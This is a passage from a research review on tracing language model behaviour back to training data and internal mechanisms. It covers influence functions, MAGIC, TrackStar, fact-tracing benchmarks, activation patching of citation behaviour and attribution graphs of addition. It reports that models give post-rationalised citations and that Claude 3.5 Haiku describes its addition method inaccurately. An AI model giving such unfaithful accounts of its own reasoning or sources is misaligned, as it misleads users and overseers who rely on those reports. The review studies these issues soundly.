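*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as a random draw from the models that a dataset could produce. A document's influence is then how its removal changes the whole distribution of models. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A measure based on averages would have missed the second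 point's importance.

Their work also gives influence functions a better justification than the original derivation did. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the formula approximates a data point's effect as traced through a long training run, and the proof doesn't require a convex loss. This supports using the formula to estimate how the distribution of models would shift more than it supports claims about what one particular retrained model would do.

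An example's influence score can depend heavily on the order of the training data. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network twice on images of digits, changing only the order of the first two examples of one digit. An example that scored high when it came early scored much lower when it came later. Across repeated runs with different shuffles, influence functions and two other standard methods often gave different examples the highest scores.

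Panda and colleagues also show that randomness in training can make it impossible to rank documents without further assumptions. Suppose removing one document always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 per cent, while removing another raises it by 1 per cent, but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who plans to train once should probably remove the first, whereas one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second. Panda and colleagues' method scores a document by how easily a statistical test could distinguish training runs that include it from runs that don't.

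### Following one training run backwards

A score that changes with the order of the data isn't necessarily wrong, since the document's real effect may also depend on when the model encountered it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, therefore ask about one specific model. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the same dataset always yields the same model and any difference must come from the removed documents. They then compute the exact effect of a tiny change in each document's importance:

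1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final weights.
2. Go back one training step, reload the weights and documents used in it, and work out how giving each document slightly more or less importance in that step would have changed the query's loss.
3. Carry the gradient back through that step to the previous weights, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each document's contributions from all the steps.

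This method requires no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It still uses a straight line to predict the effect of removing examples completely, so the prediction needs testing. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with everything else unchanged, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. On Gemma-2B, EK-FAC and another leading method did no better than guessing, although fixing every random choice in the test puts methods designed to predict the average over many runs at a disadvantage.

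Two later studies support the result for some kinds of training but not for others. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same type of image classifier and on fine-tuning a small language model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on a mix of web text and arithmetic.

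| Study | What the researchers traced | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, 1% of data removed | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, 1% removed | 0.97 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Image classifier, 1% removed | 0.91 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Image classifier, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a 92-million-parameter language model, 1% or 5% removed | Above 0.99 |
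| Lee and colleagues | Four 100-step stretches in the training of a 152-million-parameter language model | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | Full training of an 86-million-parameter language model | 0.17 and 0.22 |

The calculation failed for the full training run because the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each of the 30,518 steps it was carried back through. Over the whole run, this would multiply the gradient by more than $10^{50}$, and nearly half of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the numbers finite but didn't make them accurate. In the 86-million-parameter model, even stretches of 400 steps were too long, with a correlation of −0.08, though the batches were also smaller in that test. So MAGIC convincingly answers the criticisms of influence functions for fine-tuning or a short stretch of training, but it hasn't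 solved the problem for pretraining, where a language model learns most of its facts.

Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues found a way to combine queries, but this makes the estimates less accurate. When they used 100 backward passes for 500 queries and removed 1 per cent of the data, the correlation fell to 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model.

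Scores that are accurate for one training run may be almost unrelated to those for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in their random seed, batch size or optimiser, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which used MAGIC to study the effect of Wikipedia edits on language models, therefore scored documents under several training orders. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging over many seeds would give a document's effect on a typical model. This would presumably take a large number of runs, because the scores vary so much between them.

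### Groups of documents

The effect of removing several documents together often differs from the sum of their influence scores. In the example of the mean, the estimated effect of removing 3 is +0.25 and that of removing 10 is −1.5. Adding both to the original mean of 4 gives a prediction of 2.75, but the mean of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is three quarters of the true change when one number is removed, but half when both are. Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neural network, where the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

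The problem is worse when many documents state the same fact, because the model could have learned it without any one of them. Koh and Liang left open the question of how whole subgroups of training examples influence a model.

Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that a group's average score can hide its effect. Their arithmetic data came in four formats: worked examples, single sums, descriptions in words, and computer code. Worked examples appeared equally often among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks of text, more than twice as often as expected in each, so their average score was close to zero. Someone relying on that average would conclude that worked examples hardly mattered.

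The researchers then continued training from a point where the model was just beginning to solve the test problems, leaving out one format at a time. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Without the single sums it solved 126, and removing either of the other two formats made little difference. Ranking the four formats by their share of extreme influence scores gave the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them. This suggests that the scores contain useful information about groups, but that their average does not capture it.

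### Agents that collect their own training data

Everything so far assumes that removing a document leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. That assumption fails for systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested for post-rationalised citations. These systems learn from the results of their own attempts, so what they learn affects what they try next and therefore the data they learn from later.

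*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that chooses between two options, receives a reward, updates its preferences and chooses again. There are two ways to work out what its first experience contributed. One, which Rege calls replay, is to cancel the first update but keep the original second choice and reward. The other is to cancel the update and let the learner choose again, so it might pick a different option and get a different reward.

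With a fixed dataset, the two questions have the same answer. For a learner that collects its own data, the answers can be opposite, so an experience that appears helpful under replay may be harmful once the learner can choose for itself. Rege proves that replay can't settle the second question in general, even if a researcher knows how the learner would respond to every possible sequence of later data and how likely each sequence originally was.

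There is an exception when the learner affects its future data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known. A researcher can then reweight the recorded data to match what the changed learner would have done, provided the original learner had some chance of taking the same actions. MAGIC holds the later data fixed, so even if its calculations were exact, for an agent of this kind it would estimate only the effect of a change when the same later data are replayed.

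### What a perfect leave-one-out number would explain

Even if these difficulties disappeared and someone could find the exact effect of removing any document from a model's training data, those effects would not explain how the model came to know a fact as widely repeated as the name of Germany's capital. Almost all of them would probably be close to zero.

The result would be more useful for an obscure fact that appears in only one document. But as with passages in the context, a large effect would show that the answer depended on the document without showing how. From the document, the model might have learned the fact itself, greater familiarity with a name, or the usual style of answers to such questions. Measuring the document's influence on a particular internal component, instead of on the output, might help distinguish these possibilities.

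The worked examples in Lee and colleagues' experiment raise this difficulty. The model did very badly on the test when it was retrained without them, which is a direct measurement of their effect rather than an estimate. But the test problems used the same layout as the worked examples, so the model may have failed to learn how to combine two operations, or it may have learned this but been unable to use it in an unfamiliar layout. To find out, someone would have to give that model the same problems in words or code, or examine how it processes them.

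## Why influential documents often do not state the fact

Someone who wants to know how a model learned that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii will probably look for training sentences that say so. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, named this task fact tracing and built the first quantitative benchmark for it. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. Then they tested whether various methods could find the sentences that state the answers to questions the model could answer only after this fine-tuning.

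The main score was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so the maximum is 1. BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn, a method that compares gradients, reached 0.62 at best, or 0.68 when combined with a comparison of the model's internal representations. On invented facts about numbered entities that each had several names, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

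Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradients might do worse on real facts. The model may have partly known a fact from its earlier training, so that the new sentence hardly changed the weights, a problem they call saturation. Or the model may have inferred the fact from a different one. It could have learned the answer from "Obama was born in Honolulu", but the benchmark would usually not count that sentence as correct.

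If saturation is the main problem, the scores are missing the documents that mattered. But if models often learn facts indirectly, the scores may be right, and it may be wrong to expect influential documents to state the fact.

### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, took fact tracing to a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, scores a passage in four steps:

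1. Compute the gradient for the passage and for the query, and divide each component by its typical size, so that a few large ones don't dominate.
2. Compress each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 by random projection. Even so, the index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes.
3. Reduce the weight of directions that many passages or queries share, such as those that reflect the wording of the question.
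4. Scale each result to the same length, so that passages with large gradients have no automatic advantage, and measure how closely the passage lines up with the query.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, the method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which only two or three typically state it. Besides the usual ranking score, they used what they call a tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sentence and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The figures below are averages over each method's top ten sentences.

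| Source of the sentences | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Gecko, a text encoder | 0.620 | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| Sentences with a label saying they state the fact | – | 0.52 |

TrackStar was much worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on the sentences it retrieved raised the fact's probability more than twice as much as training on BM25's. The increase was even larger than from training on the sentences that do state the fact.

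The model had not necessarily trained on the Wikipedia sentences used in the search, so Chang and colleagues repeated the test on all of C4, which it had trained on. BM25 again had the better ranking score (0.687 against 0.338), and TrackStar again had the larger effect (2.11 percentage points against 0.83). Still, TrackStar placed a passage that states the fact in its top ten for 51.5 per cent of the facts, even though it was searching 365 million passages.

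The two goals also overlapped more as models improved. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that TrackStar got better at finding fact-stating sentences with more parameters and more training. They suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. Another possibility is that better models have cleaner gradients, which would improve the search even if the way models learn facts stayed the same. The overlap was still incomplete in the largest model, which is the one the table's figures come from.

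### Is one training step a fair test?

The tail-patch test measures something very close to what gradient methods compute. One step of training on a document $z$, with step size $\eta$, moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L(z)$. For a small step, the loss on the query $q$ then changes by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} \nabla L(z).$$

This is the similarity of the two gradients times the step size. A method that ranks documents by gradient similarity therefore chooses them by roughly the quantity the test will measure, while BM25 does not.

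This doesn't guarantee a good result. When Chang and colleagues ranked sentences by the plain product of the gradients, which is closest to the formula, the rise was only 0.35 points, less than for the sentences that state the fact. The corrections in TrackStar accounted for the rest of its advantage. Chang and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because some of the corrections penalise documents with large general effects, and concluded that the corrections remove noise.

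A more serious problem is that the test starts from the finished model. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early in training, training on that sentence again may have little effect. This could partly explain the low figure for sentences that state the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly notes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Chang and colleagues used a single step because retraining a model of this size would have taken too much computation.

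Retraining is feasible on the smaller benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced another gradient-based method, describes an experiment on 50 questions that a small mT5 model had learned to answer. The researchers removed one of three sets of text from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuned the model again, and measured the fall in accuracy:

| Text removed | Fall in accuracy |
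|---|---|
| Texts with the highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Texts with the highest BM25 scores | 10% |
| All texts with a label saying they state the fact | 12% |

TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding text that states the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 against 0.77, but better at finding text that the model needed. This matches the pattern in the TrackStar results, and the one-step objection doesn't apply here.

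Strangely, a model can lose every text that states a fact and usually still answer correctly. *TRAK* offers several explanations. The model might combine facts, such as "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt". It might also learn a pattern from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" and apply it to someone from Korea. The labels may also contain errors. Saturation is also possible, because mT5 had already seen all of Wikipedia before the experiment.

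How well a gradient method works also depends heavily on details of the test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports its own version of the retraining experiment, in which the standard TRAK score produced a fall of only 8 per cent. Chang and colleagues reproduced TRAK's good ranking score when each fact had about 300 wrong candidates, but the score dropped from 0.401 to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

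### Noise and indirect evidence in the same list

Some passages that TrackStar ranks highly make sense only as indirect evidence. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. It doesn't mention Shumye, but a model that associates the first name with Ethiopia could predict the Ethiopian capital as the place of death. Similarly, one passage says that a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam, which would help a model predict the writer's native language.

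Other passages are harder to justify. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one of the top passages repeated the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" with various lists of languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that repetition lets many slightly relevant phrases add up to a high score.

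For moderately common facts, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40 per cent contained at least part of a name from the fact. Reading a passage can't settle whether a partial match is real indirect evidence or an accident of the scoring. For the most common facts, a smaller share of passages stated the fact. Chang and colleagues think saturation may be one cause, since the model learns such facts early and their gradients have faded by the end of training.

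### Facts with a known source

Yu and colleagues tested the scoring methods on facts that a model could have learned from only one set of documents. In one task, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. If $N$ documents describe a function, a perfect method would place those documents in the top $N$.

TRAK found about 90 per cent of the documents when there was one per function, but less than 10 per cent when there were 50. The same change reduced EK-FAC's score from 70 to 45 per cent. The other gradient methods did badly throughout. Adding documents that copied the question's format but described a different function reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well in all conditions because each function has a distinctive name.

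Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the standard calculation. One is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few tokens may carry the fact. The other is the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the standard loss is $-\log p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating both gives

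$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Saturation also occurs at the level of single tokens. If training has raised the probability of the crucial token to 0.99, its gradient under the standard loss is only a hundredth of its gradient under the alternative. The token that states a fact therefore contributes less to the score as the model learns the fact better.

In one set of tests, a simple comparison of gradients found 1 per cent of the right documents. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30 per cent, changing the loss instead raised it to 35 per cent, and doing both raised it to 100 per cent. Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points.

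This is the best evidence that influence scores are noisy. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that describe them, so when a standard method ranks those documents near the bottom, indirect learning can't explain the low ranking. The change of loss also helped with real facts. In the retraining experiment, it increased the fall in accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the fall from 30 to 46 per cent.

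However, Yu and colleagues invented the facts so that nothing else in the training data would help a model guess them. Their benchmark therefore can't show how often models learn ordinary facts indirectly. It also covers only fine-tuning and single-token answers.

### Models trained without the fact

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training GPT-2-style models from scratch. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences containing that property. If only the first model got a test question right, they treated the property as learned from the removed sentences, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained it.

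The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the same pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, although BM25 found such sentences perfectly by matching the pronoun. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent with a general collection of text and 26 per cent with Wikipedia.

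Sindlinger and colleagues found that, with the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, 66 per cent of the top sentences named only one of the two things that the fact connects, for example Paris but not France. Only 19 per cent named both. This could mean that the model learned largely from how often each name occurs and which words appear around it. But 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Some sentences with one name may also state the fact by using a pronoun for the other.

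Comparing the two models' accuracy avoids these difficulties because it doesn't involve influence scores. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3.7 percentage points for the general collection, from 18.8 per cent, and by 3.2 points for Wikipedia, from 20.5 per cent. This suggests that models can learn many facts without training on any sentence that states them.

The net change was small because losses and gains partly cancelled out. The general collection supported 601 of the test facts, and the full model answered about 113 of them correctly. The model trained without the sentences failed on 52 of those 113, or 46 per cent, but got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. With Wikipedia, it failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the full model got right, or 40 per cent. Some of the gains arose because removing sentences can make a wrong answer less likely.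 Without sentences about Warsaw, for instance, a model can be less likely to give "Warsaw" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other losses and gains are probably due to chance, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and shuffled the two datasets separately.

The direct sentences mattered for many facts, but more than half of the facts survived without them. The surviving facts are the best evidence here for indirect learning, and saturation from earlier training can't explain them because these models had no earlier training. They may still overstate how much was learned indirectly. The filter could miss unusual forms of a name, and it kept sentences that mention only one of the two things if that thing was very common. The questions were multiple-choice, with 5 to 60 options, so a model could sometimes succeed by favouring a frequent name. The models were also small,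 and the influence calculation covered a sample of about 5 million sentences.

### Documents that show a method

Indirect evidence should matter more for reasoning questions, since a model can learn a method from problems with different numbers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual and reasoning questions on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for 40 questions of each kind per model. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

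Ruis and colleagues found the answers to factual questions in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

The influential documents for reasoning often showed how to solve the problem instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that explain the calculation in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that computes

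$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

for any two points. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever the numbers. That correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, though Ruis and colleagues found that some of it came from the layout of the solutions.

The researchers conclude that the models use general procedures rather than retrieving answers. They also consider whether the models retrieve answers from rare documents that happened to be missing from the sample. As evidence against this, they found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in sampled documents outside the top 500.

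Yu and colleagues' findings weaken this reply. Suppose one line of a long document contains "7 − 4 = 3". A good model predicts the "3" with near certainty, so the gradient from that token is tiny, and the score averages it with hundreds of unrelated tokens. The document might rank low even if it had helped the model learn that sum. The missing answers are therefore weaker evidence than the documents that did appear. The slope calculations were highly relevant and came up for many questions, which is hard to explain as noise.

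Even so, Ruis and colleagues did not retrain the models without those documents. They did test removal on the fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model, and removing influential documents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. This supports the method in general, but not the specific claim about slopes.

### Scoring regions of the training data

Averaging scores over many similar documents might make them less noisy. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* because they considered the scores for single documents too noisy to interpret directly. They sorted 5.68 million of OLMo3-7B's training documents by topic and format into 576 regions, such as "Social Life" in "Q&A Forum" format, and computed each region's average TrackStar score for four multiple-choice tests.

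Regional scores for SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, correlated only weakly (at most 0.22) with those for science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Scores for those three tests correlated strongly with one another (0.76 to 0.86).

To check whether the regions mattered, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, further training that makes a model worse on chosen documents. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents on the same topic. The table shows the median extra accuracy lost by targeting the influential documents.

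| Test | Extra loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing. The figures for the two knowledge tests are small and uncertain, and for science reasoning the random documents did slightly more damage. Matlin and colleagues say that unlearning supports the view that regions matter in aggregate but doesn't identify individual documents as causes.

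Averaging reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones. The highest-scoring region for SocialIQA was literature in the format of customer support, at 16 standard deviations above the mean. Documents there average 245 words, far below the whole sample's average of about 1,850 tokens. Document length may account for part of this result, because TrackStar scales gradients to the same length, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that very short texts got inflated scores when they did the same. Averaging can also hide effects that cancel out, as it did for the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

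### An audit that relies on one method

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods of scoring training documents. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text encoders, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

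Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently, and the correlation between gradient methods and text encoders was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for text encoders paired with word matching. These figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. Two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would count as predicting each other perfectly.

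Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and Schoenegger and Roth deliberately did not measure that. It also doesn't show that all the scores are noise, because word matching and gradients measure different things and should disagree whenever a model learns from text that doesn't state the fact. But most of 1,000 random documents probably have almost no effect on a given answer, so their order may mean very little under any method.

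A low rank from one method isn't good evidence that a document had no influence. Suppose an auditor uses BM25 to investigate why a model gives a false date for a treaty. The search may find the page that contains the false date but miss the pages that led the model to confuse two treaties. A gradient method might find those pages, or it might return something irrelevant, such as a podcast advertisement. Using both methods would produce a better list of candidates, but even if they agreed, the auditor would still need to remove the documents and retrain the model to test their influence.

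Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports the desired claim. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the methods before seeing any results and then reporting the results from every method.

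## What a mechanistic explanation adds and where it fails

Researchers look inside a trained network to find out how it produces an answer, not just which documents the answer depended on. They try to identify the components that compute the output, then test their account by interfering with those components.

### Activation patching

An activation is the numerical output of a component, such as an attention head, while the model processes a particular text. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe activation patching as three runs:

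1. Run the model on the original prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that lacks the information of interest, and record those activations too.
3. Run it again on one of the two prompts, but replace one component's activations with those from the other run.

Copying a component's activations from the altered run into the original tests whether the behaviour needs that component, and copying them from the original into the altered run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

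Van Dort and Heuss used this method to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of Uganda and supplied the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." For the second run, they replaced the document with an irrelevant sentence with the same structure.

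After the answer, the model can open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured the difference $D$ between the logits of these two tokens. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}.$$

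Suppose $D$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's activations into the irrelevant run raises $D$ from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, so that component restores a quarter of the citing behaviour.

They describe three stages:

- **Matching the name.** The first layer adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this on to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both runs, yet swapping the activation at that second "Uganda" is enough to restore citing or break it. The activation therefore seems to record that the document mentions the same name.
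- **Checks in the middle layers.** Many components in layers 10 to 20 contribute. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10 to 30 per cent.
- **A late decision.** Later components raise the logit of the bracket relative to that of the full stop. The measure can't show whether they encourage citing or discourage ending the sentence.

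Citing is easier to disrupt than to produce, as we would expect if it requires several conditions to hold at once. Van Dort and Heuss offer the middle-layer checks only as a hypothesis, because patching shows which components matter but not how information travels between them.

An experiment could still test this account. If the model relies heavily on matching names, it should sometimes cite a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

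### Citing and answering as separate processes

If the model cited the document because it had taken "Kampala" from it, its internal representation of the answer should strongly affect its decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss found that this representation was not among the most decisive influences, which supports their conclusion that citing can run in parallel to answering.

The evidence is only suggestive. Van Dort and Heuss did not map the components that produce the answer, so these may overlap with the components that trigger the citation. A head that carries "Kampala" from the document to the answer might also help to trigger the citation. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two runs, so it would miss any property of the answer that citing requires if that property is the same in both.

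Van Dort and Heuss then tried to control citing by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of components the model needs for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of factual accuracy. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, since across the full set of questions larger outputs produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and smaller outputs reduced both.

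Turning up the same components raised the share of HotpotQA's multi-document questions with correct citations from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent of 6,808. This strict measure counts citations as correct only if the model cites all the required documents and no others. Some of the remaining failures were only differences in format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a bracket.

None of this shows that the citations became more faithful. Removing a citation to an irrelevant document does eliminate an unfaithful one. But if the model answered from memory, a restored citation is still post-rationalised, and the measures can't detect this because they test only whether the cited documents support the answer.

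One could test this by changing the fact in the document, as Abbas and colleagues did, and comparing the components' activity when the model follows the change with their activity when it ignores it. If the activity is the same, turning the components up just makes the model cite more.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers have traced some of the steps that produce an answer itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps between a prompt and one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build them:

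1. Train a second network to imitate the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token position separately. The second network is made of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, but a feature often matches something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.
2. For one prompt, replace the MLP layers with the features, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Keep the attention patterns from the original run.
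3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Discard the minor contributions, and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. Test the resulting account by suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph shows two main kinds of path. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds only the exact last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in an addition table and leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the estimate near 92 and the last digit 5 give 95.

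When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98. The approximate path still supplied the tens digit, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit coming from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicts that the last digit will change, but not always what it will change to.

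Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. The graph for that conversation contained the same addition features as the graph for the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process.

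A list of arithmetic documents could not have revealed this. It would presumably include lessons on carrying, which would look like the source of the model's method because they match the model's own description of it. They may well be the source of that description. When OLMoTrace matched a line of arithmetic to training text, the match did not show whether the model had calculated the result or remembered it. For 36 + 59, the graph and the interventions indicate that the model looks up the last digit and estimates the rest.

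The graph also led to uses of addition that a search for arithmetic would miss. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a bibliography, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Researchers have proposed more than one account of how language models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark find that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles turning the hand of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues regard this account as complementary to their own, but say that some important features, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit the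 helix.

### How much an attribution graph covers

The features reproduce the original model only roughly, and small errors add up from layer to layer. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for a smaller 18-layer model. Even in the smaller model, replacing the MLP layers completely with features gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

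The error terms make the graph's output match the model's exactly, but nobody can interpret them. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. The graph contained almost nothing but error terms at the words of the request, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the output, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. This is a serious gap for anyone studying citations, because attention carries information from a passage to the answer. For the question about Germany, a graph might show that "Berlin" in the passage contributed to "Berlin" in the answer. That would be valuable,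 but the graph wouldn't show why the model attended to that word.

The intervention tests are somewhat biased in the graphs' favour, because Ameisen and colleagues usually altered whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where doing so had the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

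Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from those successes. The addition case is therefore good evidence that a model can add this way, but it doesn't show that the method would explain a typical answer.

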